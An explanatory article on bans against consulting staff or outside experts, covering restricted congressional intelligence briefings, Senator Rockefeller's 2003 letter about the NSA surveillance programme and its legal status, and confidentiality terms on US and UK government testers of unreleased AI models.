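# Bans on consulting staff or outside experts in restricted intelligence briefings and government AI testing

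## What is a consultation ban, and who works under one?

A consultation ban is a rule, contract term or custom that stops a person who has seen secret material from seeking help in judging it. Some bans are absolute, and others allow consultation if the owner of the secret consents. A ban matters most when it falls on an overseer, someone whose job is to decide whether a secret programme is lawful or an unreleased product is safe, because the same person seldom has both access and expertise. Suppose an intelligence agency briefs a senator on a new way of collecting telephone records, on the condition that she consult no one. She is not an engineer or an expert in surveillance law, but she can't ask a lawyer whether the programme has a legal basis or an engineer whether its filters discard what the agency promises to discard.

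Two groups of overseers work under something like a consultation ban: a handful of leaders in the US Congress, who hear about the most sensitive intelligence programmes in restricted briefings, and government scientists in the United States and Britain, who test AI models before developers release them. In the best-known complaint, a 2003 letter, Senator Jay Rockefeller objected that he could not consult staff or counsel about a surveillance programme. The scientists' confidentiality terms may limit what they can show to an outside specialist, meaning an expert whom the testing body does not employ and who is not covered by its access to the material. Members of Congress have described their restrictions in public, but the AI testing agreements do not appear to be public, and accounts of their terms rely on published templates and government orders.

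### Notes, counsel and colleagues

Critics of restricted briefings tend to group several different restrictions together. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) quotes critics who object that the members being briefed cannot take notes, get advice from their counsel or discuss the matter with colleagues on their own committee.

A rule against taking notes makes later consultation worse, though it is not strictly a consultation ban because it doesn't keep anyone else out. A member who eventually gets permission to talk to a lawyer must reconstruct a technical programme from memory, and cannot check whether this year's briefing matches last year's.

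Barring members of Congress from consulting staff and counsel deprives them of expertise. Members deal with dozens of subjects and rely on aides for the detail, and the intelligence committees have aides with security clearances for this purpose. Barring members from talking to each other prevents them from sharing what they noticed. A senator's colleague may know no more about encryption than the senator does, but may have noticed something the senator missed. A committee can also act only if enough of its members know there is something to act on.

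These restrictions do not always occur together. Before Congress had intelligence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service, briefings were oral and often cursory, but one or two senior staff members could attend with the committee leaders. By contrast, Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, reportedly said that under President George W. Bush he could have neither legal counsel nor subject experts with him at restricted briefings, and that "we were at a huge disadvantage". On some occasions, though, the two leaders of the House committee have reportedly agreed to pass what they heard to their party leaders. "Briefed alone" can therefore describe quite different situations, depending on which kind of help was missing.

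AI testers, by contrast, work in teams and keep records of what a model does, so a ban on notes or on talking to colleagues is probably not their problem. Their terms may instead restrict showing the material to outside experts, a limit similar to the exclusion of counsel.

This section is about consulting advisers, not telling the public. A senator who asks a cleared committee lawyer whether a programme is legal adds one person to those who know, and that person is under the same duty of secrecy, whereas giving the story to a newspaper makes it public. Showing a model's output to a virologist under a nondisclosure agreement differs from posting it online in the same way. Leaking and whistleblowing raise separate questions about when disclosure is justified and what protection the discloser deserves. The two subjects get confused because people guarding a secret see every adviser as one more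 person who might leak it, and a rule meant to stop leaks can easily stop advice as well.

### The congressional setting

Until the mid-1970s, Congress supervised the intelligence agencies loosely and informally. Congressional investigations then documented a pattern of misconduct by the agencies, and the House and the Senate each set up an intelligence committee. The Senate resolution creating its committee called on the executive branch to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including covert action and the collection of information.

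*Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) gives the statutory definition of covert action as US government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Secretly arming a foreign rebel group would count, but listening to a foreign government's telephone calls ordinarily would not, because its purpose is to learn something rather than to change conditions abroad. Before a covert action can go ahead, the President must make a "finding", a formal determination that the activity supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The President must ordinarily report the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts.

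The exception for especially sensitive operations came out of the Iran hostage crisis. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter attempted to rescue American embassy staff held in Iran, and he did not tell the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared a leak. The mission failed, and Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed the committees only afterwards. Most members seem to have taken this calmly. One senior Republican on the Senate committee said "To hell with the Congress" and argued that telling more people put more lives in danger.

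Birch Bayh, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was reportedly furious. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought Carter's silence showed distrust of the committee, and said that anyone who leaked such a thing "would be hung up by his thumbs". He also suggested that a future president who feared disclosure could tell a special subcommittee of five or seven members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

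Later that year Congress adopted something close to this. The 1980 statute lets the President limit advance notice of a covert action to eight members if he determines this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight, known as the Gang of Eight, are the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

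Bayh complained that nobody in Congress knew, and his remedy was to make sure that somebody did. Whether those few could understand what they heard was a separate problem, though the sponsors did hope for informed judgement. The Senate report of 1980, which Erwin quotes, describes the leaders as people "who have special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters". That fairly describes a long-serving committee chair, though even a chair lacks the technical knowledge of a cryptographer. It less obviously describes a party leader, who has a whole chamber to run.

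Congress has since tightened the procedure. In the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration secretly used profits from arms sales to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Afterwards, in 1991, legislators wrote that the President should use the procedure only for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". The intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010 added a requirement that the President give written reasons for a restricted notice. Within 180 days, he must also either open the finding to all members of the two committees or give them a statement of why he still cannot.

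The Gang of Four, an older and less formal arrangement, consists of the four intelligence committee leaders without the four party leaders. Since 1980 its briefings have mostly concerned sensitive programmes other than covert actions, especially intelligence collection. No statute creates it, and neither committee's rules mention it. The executive branch began this practice before the committees existed and continued it afterwards, and the committees' leaders generally accepted it. Bayh, for example, recalled that the President sometimes told him but not the full committee, and that he suggested to Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican, that "we keep it to ourselves". In a couple of other cases, the two men decided to tell the full committee.

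To use the Gang of Eight, a president must by law determine that vital interests are at stake and explain why in writing. Gang of Four briefings rest on custom, which sets no such conditions. The bans on notes, counsel and discussion are a separate legal question, because a law about who hears a secret does not necessarily determine what those people may do next. The bans have less legal force than the solemnity of the briefings suggests.

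### The AI setting

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Developers usually have a working model for some time before the public can use it. Pre-deployment testing takes place in that period, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this testing gives government agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses in cyberspace, and that they may discover vulnerabilities or routes to abuse before anyone else can exploit them.

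In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The centre was renamed again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it had negotiated those agreements as CAISI.

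By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would normally block. The material is sensitive both because the model is a trade secret and because its answers without the usual safeguards may be dangerous.

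Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates from the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse.

Both bodies depend on developers' willingness to give them access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The US government played a part by asking American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, a decision it had reversed by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

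American testing is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, provides for a framework in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply, and the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that, more recently, six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors will be hired by the companies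 rather than the government.

A developer's freedom to refuse a government is limited, even when testing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Still, a developer that may refuse testing altogether is well placed to bargain over the terms, including who else sees the results.

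The terms matter because CAISI concentrates on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a background in machine learning does not equip anyone to judge all three. If a model with its safeguards off produces a protocol for growing a dangerous virus, a tester can see that the text is fluent and detailed. But it takes someone who has done that kind of laboratory work to judge whether the protocol would work, whether it goes beyond the textbooks, and whether it solves the step at which an amateur would normally fail. Similarly, a model may find a flaw in the software that runs a water-treatment plant, and it may take an engineer who knows such plants to say whether the flaw could cause physical harm or whether some mechanical safeguard would prevent it.

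No testing body could employ an expert for every such question, and CAISI is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader. CAISI can also draw on contractors. Signature Science has announced an agreement, worth up to $3 million, under which CAISI can order pre-deployment testing of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Such a contractor is already part of the testing arrangement. Consultation is harder when a model does something unexpected halfway through a test and the relevant specialist has not been signed up because nobody foresaw the need.

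Classification can further limit who may be consulted. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but the executive order also sets up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross its threshold. A specialist consulted there would presumably need a security clearance as well as the developer's agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this design because the same official sets and applies the standard, and no outside party has the technical ability to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have the secure facilities and technical staff for such work.

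## What did Senator Rockefeller object to in 2003?

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to begin what became known as the President's Surveillance Program. The NSA could listen to calls and read emails inside the United States if it believed that one end was abroad and that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. It also collected metadata in bulk, including from people with no connection to terrorism. Metadata shows which numbers or addresses people used, and when and for how long they communicated. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a special court to approve electronic surveillance inside the country, but the NSA ran the programme without that court's orders.

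Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee*, give the fullest account of how Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, learned of the programme and what he did about it. They worked for him and relied partly on his recollections, so the account is friendly, but declassified NSA records confirm several of its dates.

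### Who knew about the programme

The White House decided which members of Congress could know about the programme. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, could clear his own operational staff but needed White House approval to brief a member of Congress, according to the *NSA IG Report*, a working draft by the agency's Office of the Inspector General that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden later leaked. Hayden recalled telling Vice President Dick Cheney that he was worried about the programme's politics but not its lawfulness. After some hesitation, the White House let him brief the four leaders of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, and two senior senators responsible for defence spending heard about it later. By June 2002 more than 500 people had clearance for the programme, apparently including only six members of Congress.

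Rockefeller was not one of the six, although he had sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since January 2001. In October 2002, Hayden testified publicly to the House and Senate committees' joint investigation of the September 11 attacks. He asked the members to find out from their constituents where Americans wanted to draw the line between security and liberty. According to Adler and colleagues, 13 of the Senate committee's 15 members and 18 of the House committee's 20 members did not know about the programme, which was then a year old.

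In January 2003 Rockefeller became the committee's vice chairman, its senior Democrat, and the White House admitted him to the briefings. According to a declassified timeline by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency briefed him on 29 January along with the other three committee leaders: Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, and Porter Goss and Jane Harman of the House committee. Harman was also new to these briefings. *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, reproduces her later account of what officials told her. They said that al-Qaeda would switch to other channels if it learned what the NSA could do. She could not discuss the programme with anyone, even her colleagues on the committee or its professional staff.

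Officials also assured Harman that the programme complied with the law and that the most senior people in the Justice Department reviewed it every 45 to 60 days. Without her own lawyer, she had no good way to check this. The assurance was also weaker than it sounded, because department officials later found what they considered serious flaws in the early legal analysis, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint report by several agencies' inspectors general.

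### The letter of 17 July

On 17 July 2003 the same four members discussed the programme with Cheney, Hayden and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. Rockefeller wrote Cheney a letter by hand that day.

Rockefeller began his letter by saying that the activities they had discussed "raise profound oversight issues". Judging the activities took technical and legal knowledge, and he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Security restrictions kept him from consulting people who had that knowledge, and he complained of "my inability to consult staff or counsel on my own". He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

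Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that he couldn't tell whether the programme was acceptable, and that he could not endorse something he was unable to evaluate. He did not call the programme illegal or ask Cheney to stop it, and his objection would hold even if it had been lawful and well run. More reassurance from the same officials would do little to answer the objection, since he had no independent way to check what they told him.

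The words "on my own" matter because Rockefeller could ask the NSA questions. The inspector general's draft lists him among the members whose inquiries the agency answered, and Hayden insisted that he did not just "flip through slides" and that his briefings lasted as long as the listeners wanted. But the answers came from the people running the programme. Near the end of the letter, Rockefeller asked for "independent legal or technical expertise" and wrote that without it and more information he could not settle his "lingering concerns".

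Rockefeller knew roughly what FISA required, because in September 2001 he had co-sponsored a bill that would, among other things, have lengthened some surveillance orders under it. That was probably enough to make him uneasy, but not enough to decide whether a president could bypass the Act in wartime, as John Yoo of the Justice Department had concluded. A committee lawyer would at least have known to ask for Yoo's legal opinion on this constitutional question and where to look for its weak points.

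### Why he mentioned John Poindexter

Rockefeller wrote in the letter that as he thought about the meeting, "John Poindexter's TIA project sprung to mind", which added to his worry about the administration's direction on security, technology and surveillance. TIA, or Total Information Awareness, was a Defense Department research project to look for terrorists by searching large collections of personal records for suspicious patterns. Poindexter, who ran it, had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, and that history did not reassure the project's critics.

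Rockefeller's briefing came as the Senate was cutting off money for data mining aimed at American citizens. According to emptywheel, the Senate voted unanimously the next day to block funding for Total Information Awareness. If the NSA was secretly running a similar program, it was doing what the Senate was about to forbid.

It isn't clear how much Rockefeller had understood. Bulk metadata suits the kind of pattern search Poindexter had in mind, so the comparison suggests that Rockefeller saw, or at least suspected, that the programme went beyond the calls of known terrorists. He gave no details, and could hardly have done so in a letter of this kind. Harman's account of the January briefing mentions only al-Qaeda's communications. Emptywheel infers from this that she did not share Rockefeller's worry about data mining, and asks why the committee leaders could not at least talk to each other.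 The inference may read too much into her silence, because she was writing in 2008 about a programme that was still largely classified.

At a hearing after Hayden had left the NSA, another senator, who had helped to close Total Information Awareness, raised the same suspicion by asking whether Poindexter's programmes were "going on somewhere else". The Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said they didn't know. Hayden, by then Negroponte's deputy, said he would like to answer in closed session, according to the excerpts in emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007).

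### Writing without help

Before he wrote the letter, Rockefeller spoke to Chris Mellon, the staff director for the committee's Democrats. According to Adler and colleagues, he did not divulge what was in the briefing. Mellon could presumably advise on procedure, such as whom to write to and whether to keep a copy, but he could not say whether the programme was legal because he did not know what it was. The conversation shows that Rockefeller read the restriction as covering the content of the briefing, and felt free to tell an aide that he had a problem.

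The restriction seems to have covered even clerical help. James Risen, one of the two *New York Times* reporters who exposed the programme, wrote in his 2006 book *State of War* that Rockefeller told the White House he was planning a letter of objection, and that officials replied that he had to write it himself. Risen doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that a typist would have read the letter. Rockefeller put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms, and told Cheney in the letter that he was doing so to have a record.

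Cheney did not reply. Rockefeller later said he had no idea whether the vice president had seen the letter, according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*. The Senate committee's leaders received no further briefing on the programme for almost eight months, until the White House called an emergency meeting on 10 March 2004 during a dispute with the Justice Department over the programme's legality.

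The NSA needed telephone companies' help to reach the calls and emails, and taking part was voluntary. In June 2003 the general counsel of one company, which the inspector general's draft calls Company C, asked the Attorney General for a written opinion that the programme was lawful. On 8 August, three weeks after Rockefeller wrote to Cheney, the Attorney General sent a letter stating that the request was lawful and directing the company to comply. Earlier, in April, another company's general counsel had wanted to consult an outside lawyer. The NSA decided that the help the company could offer did not justify the risk of telling one more person, and dropped the company.

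Neither company got independent advice, but both could refuse to provide something the NSA wanted, which is why Company C at least got an answer. Rockefeller could withhold only his endorsement, and the programme continued without it.

### How the letter became public

The *New York Times* published its story in mid-December 2005. On 17 December Bush confirmed in a radio address that the programme existed and said the administration had briefed leaders in Congress on it more than a dozen times. Rockefeller thought Bush was presenting those briefings as consent. He released his 2003 letter on 19 December, after Hayden confirmed that it held no classified information. In an accompanying statement, reproduced in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference when he said Congress had approved* (2005), Rockefeller said the administration had never given the briefed members a chance "to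 either approve or disapprove the NSA program" and had prohibited them from sharing any information with colleagues, including other members of the intelligence committees.

The letter contained nothing classified, but it spent two and a half years in a sealed envelope. Publishing it in 2003 would have revealed that the government had a secret surveillance programme, and that the programme reminded Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, of Total Information Awareness. After Bush's address, the letter no longer revealed any secrets. Rockefeller had understood the secrecy to be permanent, and told NBC News, "You can't discuss it with anybody as long as you live."

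Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee when the programme began, said that she, like Rockefeller, had sent the administration a letter expressing strong concerns, but that she couldn't release it because it was classified (The Washington Times, 2005). She was apparently referring to her letter to the NSA of 11 October 2001. She wrote that letter two weeks before the first congressional briefing, to ask for briefings and to question the president's authority to conduct wiretapping, according to *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006).

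Rockefeller was complaining about a Gang of Four briefing. His letter lists the participants in the July meeting, and the only members of Congress among them were the four committee leaders. Accounts of the letter often mistakenly describe the meeting as a briefing of the Gang of Eight, which also includes the party leaders. Harman used that name for the January briefing, and Adler and colleagues use it loosely for the briefings that Rockefeller began to attend in 2003. The party leaders first joined the committee leaders on 10 March 2004, according to the inspector general's timeline. A 2006 memo from Negroponte's office has the same list for that date, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers contradict AG's testimony*.

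Several reports in 2005 also called the July meeting his first briefing. UPI attributed this to his staff, Talking Points Memo repeated it, and his own press release described 17 July as the day he first learned of the programme. Adler and colleagues say he also had a briefing in January, which fits both the NSA's timeline and Harman's recollection. The drafters of the release may not have known about the January briefing, since Rockefeller couldn't have told them.

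In December 2005 Rockefeller defended himself by saying that he had made his concerns known from the first day he learned of the programme. If that day was 29 January 2003, his only published objection came more than five months later, and his own account is the only evidence of what he said in January.

### Could he have done more?

Democratic senators gave Rockefeller a standing ovation at their lunch on 20 December. The same day Roberts issued a scathing statement, which The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* prints in full. "Feigning helplessness", he wrote, was not one of the tools a senator had for influencing the executive branch. He said Rockefeller could have taken his concerns to Roberts or other members who knew about the programme, objected to Cheney during the briefings, or pursued legislation. Roberts did not remember him objecting, but did remember him expressing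 "vocal support" to Cheney on many occasions, most recently two weeks before.

Rockefeller answered that he had told the vice president and "others who were briefed" about his concerns, and that the White House had never addressed them. He said the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress fully and allow adequate oversight. Reporters asked the White House spokesman, Scott McClellan, how lawmakers could have acted on what they learned. McClellan replied, "You should ask members of Congress that question," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*.

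The two senators' memories of what Rockefeller said to others can't both be right, and no public record of the meetings settles which is. The letter is some evidence for Rockefeller's account. He began it by saying that he was writing "to reiterate" his concerns, which would be an odd word to use with someone who had been at the meeting a few hours earlier and heard him raise none. The letter also shows that he raised his objections with Cheney directly in writing, even if he didn't voice them at the meeting.

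Some evidence also supports Roberts. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member of Congress had ever suggested stopping the programme. According to Media Matters (2006), when an interviewer asked him that February whether any of the members had objected, he replied that no briefing had left him thinking the NSA needed to change anything. Shortly before the *New York Times* story appeared, Hayden asked Rockefeller to tell the paper's editors about his support for the programme. Rockefeller didn't do it, but Hayden would probably not have asked someone he regarded as an opponent.

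Most of this evidence, though, concerns whether Rockefeller opposed the programme, and his letter had said that he couldn't judge it. A senator who is told that a programme is legal and is protecting the country, but can't check either claim, may well make supportive remarks in the meeting without having a basis for an opinion. Roberts's memory of those remarks could be accurate and still not answer Rockefeller's complaint.

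Roberts's suggestions would not have helped much with it either. Rockefeller was free to talk to Roberts, but Roberts had also been on the committee for only two years when he became chairman, had heard the same briefings and was under the same restrictions. Legislation was harder than Roberts implied. The Senate could vote against Total Information Awareness because senators knew about it. To win a similar vote against the NSA's programme, Rockefeller would have needed the support of colleagues who had never heard of it, and the White House had forbidden him to tell them. Roberts came close to conceding the point in May 2006, when the administration finally briefed both full committees before a confirmation hearing for Hayden. He said there was "no way we could fulfill our collective constitutional responsibilities without that ...".

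Roberts has a stronger case about what happened after the letter. Rockefeller had three more recorded briefings before the programme became public, one in March 2004 and two in 2005, and Adler and colleagues mention no second letter about it. He told NBC News that writing to Cheney was his only recourse and that this was "the protocol". That may be true, but he could have written again when no answer came, or asked to consult one named lawyer with the right clearance. Neither he nor his staff has said publicly that he did either.

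In early 2009, in his last weeks as vice president, Cheney told CBS that he had always thought of Rockefeller's letter as "a bit of a CYA letter", written to protect its author, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. He said that in the crucial meetings everybody had "signed up" to the programme and "nobody objected". He described asking the congressional leaders whether the programme should continue and whether it needed authorisation from Congress. That sounds more like the disputed meeting of March 2004 than the briefing in July 2003, so his account may be weak evidence of what Rockefeller did on the day he wrote the letter.

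Cheney added that Rockefeller couldn't find the letter in 2005 and had to ask the vice president's office for a copy. But NBC News reported at the time that Rockefeller had fetched his own copy from the committee's secure rooms, and Roberts, who had no wish to help him, wrote that Rockefeller had kept one in the committee's vault. If Cheney's story is true, his office had received the letter and kept it.

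The charge that Rockefeller was protecting himself is partly fair, since he wrote openly that he wanted a record. But that doesn't make his complaint false, and he had good reason to want a record. More than five years later, Cheney was still treating the lack of objections in those meetings as agreement.

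## Is the ban on briefed members of Congress binding law?

Congress has legislated about whom the President may tell of a covert action, but apparently never about what those people may do afterwards, such as take notes, ask a committee lawyer or compare impressions with a colleague. Rockefeller told NBC News that writing to Cheney was "the protocol", but no statute contains such a protocol. Executive branch officials impose the bans orally, and members comply. Defying a ban could still be risky, because other laws protect classified information and the same officials largely decide who gets future briefings.

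### What section 503(c) requires

Section 503 of the National Security Act of 1947, codified as *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093), governs covert action. Subsection (c) contains the Gang of Eight exception, which applies if the President determines that "it is essential to limit access to the finding" because vital interests are at stake. Besides the eight, the President may inform any other members of the congressional leadership. The subsection has no similar provision for aides or for ordinary committee members who know the subject.

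A President who uses this option must give his reasons in writing and send a signed copy of the finding to the chairman of each committee. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, give them a general description of it, and keep a record of which members he informed and when. Section 503 places all of these duties on the President and contains nothing about whether the eight may take notes, bring staff or talk to colleagues. Erwin describes it as "largely silent on what happens after the President exercises this particular option".

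The sentence Congress enacted in 1991 only specifies to whom the President may report. If the legislators who negotiated it had also wanted to bind the eight people who receive the report, they could easily have added a clause. Someone defending the ban could still point to the words "limit access". If the President has found it essential that only eight people have access, a leader who describes the finding to an aide seems to defeat the purpose. The 1980 Act referred to limiting "prior notice", which concerns who hears before the operation starts. Congress changed this to "access to the finding" in 1991, and access sounds more like something that continues. The negotiators also wanted knowledge of such operations kept to "as few individuals as possible".

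The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, addressed this question in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006), written a month after the surveillance programme became public. Cumming wrote that one could argue that no law restricts whether and how the committees' leaders share what they hear with their members, and that apparently no law sets out procedures for giving the information to committee staff with the right clearances. In 2013 CRS repeated the first point, writing that "arguably" no statute restricts such sharing after either a Gang of Four or a Gang of Eight briefing.

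The finding on staff is weaker than the one on members. If no statute sets a procedure for cleared staff, no statute excludes them, but a committee lawyer who wants to be briefed has no provision to cite either. The first point covers only the chairs and senior minority members of the committees, not the four party leaders, who have no intelligence committee of their own to share with.

The committees' own rules look more generous. In 2006, according to Cumming, both committees gave every member access at all times to papers and other material the committee received from any source. Both also reserved the right to decide what their staff could see. These rules concern material in hard copy, though, and are of little use if a restricted briefing produces none. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes restricted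 notifications as taking place "without any written record or notetaking".

The chairman gets a signed copy of a covert action finding. Read literally, the 2006 rules would have let every committee member see it, unless a document sent to the chairman doesn't count as one the committee has received. A President would no doubt reply that a statute takes precedence over a committee rule.

### The procedures that Congress expected

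In 1980 Congress expected the committees to settle these matters themselves. Senator Daniel Inouye proposed the provision allowing only eight members to be told, and the Senate Intelligence Committee adopted it on 6 May. The committee unanimously approved the whole bill two days later. The bill required the President and the committees each to establish the procedures needed to carry it out.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), says the President's procedures were "intended to apply to the Executive branch" and might, for example, specify which official would supply certain information. The committees would write their own procedures, which might assign particular members to receive highly sensitive information on behalf of the others. On this reading, the President could tell his own officials whom to brief, but only the Senate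 could tell senators what to do after a briefing.

Senator Walter Huddleston, who had introduced the bill and managed it on the Senate floor, said there that the full committees would learn of an operation "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate", and that the committees would establish the procedures for this. His statement is evidence of what Congress intended, but it is not legally binding. It concerned informing the committees, so it better supports a leader who wants to tell a colleague than one who wants to ask a lawyer. Still, it would be odd if a leader could tell the whole committee but not one cleared lawyer who works for it.

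As far as Erwin could tell in 2013, the committees never wrote procedures for Gang of Eight notifications. Their rules cover the conduct of business in detail but don't appear to address these notifications. Any procedures that existed seemed to have come "at the executive branch's insistence, according to congressional participants". Erwin's only cited evidence for this is a letter from Harman, in which she lists the restrictions but doesn't say who imposed them. Her later account and Rockefeller's 2005 statement are better evidence, because in them both members say the administration forbade them to share what they heard.

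The Senate committee negotiated some reporting rules in an informal agreement, known as the Casey Accords, with William Casey, Reagan's Director of Central Intelligence. In 1986 Casey and the committee's leaders added a promise of prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they reportedly agreed to this several months after Reagan had signed a finding that authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. The committee's leaders apparently did not know about that transfer when they negotiated the promise. Such an agreement depends on the good faith of the people who hold the secret, and the committee had no easy way to discover a breach.

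### What officials told the members

Harman wrote to President Bush on 4 January 2006, about three weeks after the *New York Times* story. She objected to the bans on notes, counsel and talking to colleagues, but argued that the limited briefings were illegal, not the bans themselves. Harman (2006) argued that the exception for briefing only eight members applies to covert actions, and that the NSA programme was not one because it gathered intelligence. She concluded that the law required the administration to brief both full committees, and that its failure to do so was "a continuing violation of the National Security Act".

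Harman also cited a provision that bars officials from using the Act to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. If an official can tell the committee without making an unauthorised disclosure, the committee's senior Democrat presumably can too.

Cumming largely agreed with her that restricting notice of a collection programme "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". The administration could answer that the Act tells officials to have due regard for protecting sources and methods, and that the committees' leaders had accepted such restricted briefings for years. But Cumming noted that when Congress accepted the need to protect sources and methods, it spoke of holding back "certain sensitive aspects" of a programme, and did not explicitly recognise a right to conceal the programme's existence.

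Officials in the next administration were closer to Harman's view. Dennis Blair, nominated as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the law did not expressly allow a Gang of Eight notice for the NSA programme or for the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Leon Panetta, nominated to run the CIA, called such a notice "inappropriate" for the NSA programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). If restricted briefings had no clear basis in statute, there was even less statutory basis for the oral conditions attached to them.

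Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate until early 2005, described similar conditions to *Newsweek*. Officials briefed him in the White House Situation Room and forbade him to take notes, bring staff or discuss what he heard with anyone. "You don't even know what questions to ask," he said in the interview, which Media Matters quotes. *Newsweek* dated his briefings to 2002 and 2004. The NSA inspector general's timeline shows party leaders joining the briefings only in March 2004, so the 2002 briefing was either missing from the agency's list or misdated. Daschle's and Harman's later accounts of the conditions still match closely, although he was a party leader in the Senate and she was a committee leader in the House.

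Reyes's complaint that he could bring neither counsel nor experts suggests that publicity did not end the practice. He became chairman of the House committee in 2007, more than a year after the row over the NSA programme, when his party controlled the House. He still reportedly said that the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that lawmakers cannot always choose whether to share a secret.

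Bayh seems to have thought it was his choice, since he and Goldwater decided between themselves when to inform their committee. In 2009 Panetta described a middle position. If lives were at stake, he would share a secret only with the committees' leaders, but he would try to reach "a mutual understanding" with them about how to handle it within their committees, including when to brief everyone. Neither man spoke as if a fixed legal rule settled the matter, and the terms have varied with the people involved, as one would expect of a custom.

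Harman later said she "was finally free to consult constitutional experts" once the newspaper had published its story, according to the law blog Balkinization (2008). She called a former general counsel of the CIA that Saturday and got her first inkling from the call that the programme did not comply with FISA. She does not mention any official releasing her from the ban, and she seems to have decided for herself that it covered only what was still secret.

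### Could a member be punished for asking?

The Constitution protects members of Congress from being "questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either house. The Supreme Court applied this Speech or Debate Clause to classified material in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Senator Mike Gravel had read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Court held that the clause protected Gravel and the aide who helped him, because legislators can't do their work without aides. The clause did not protect their arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

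If a senator asks a committee lawyer whether a secret programme is legal, a court might well treat the conversation as legislative work, because the senator is preparing to oversee the programme. A court would be less likely to treat a call to a friend at a law firm that way. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

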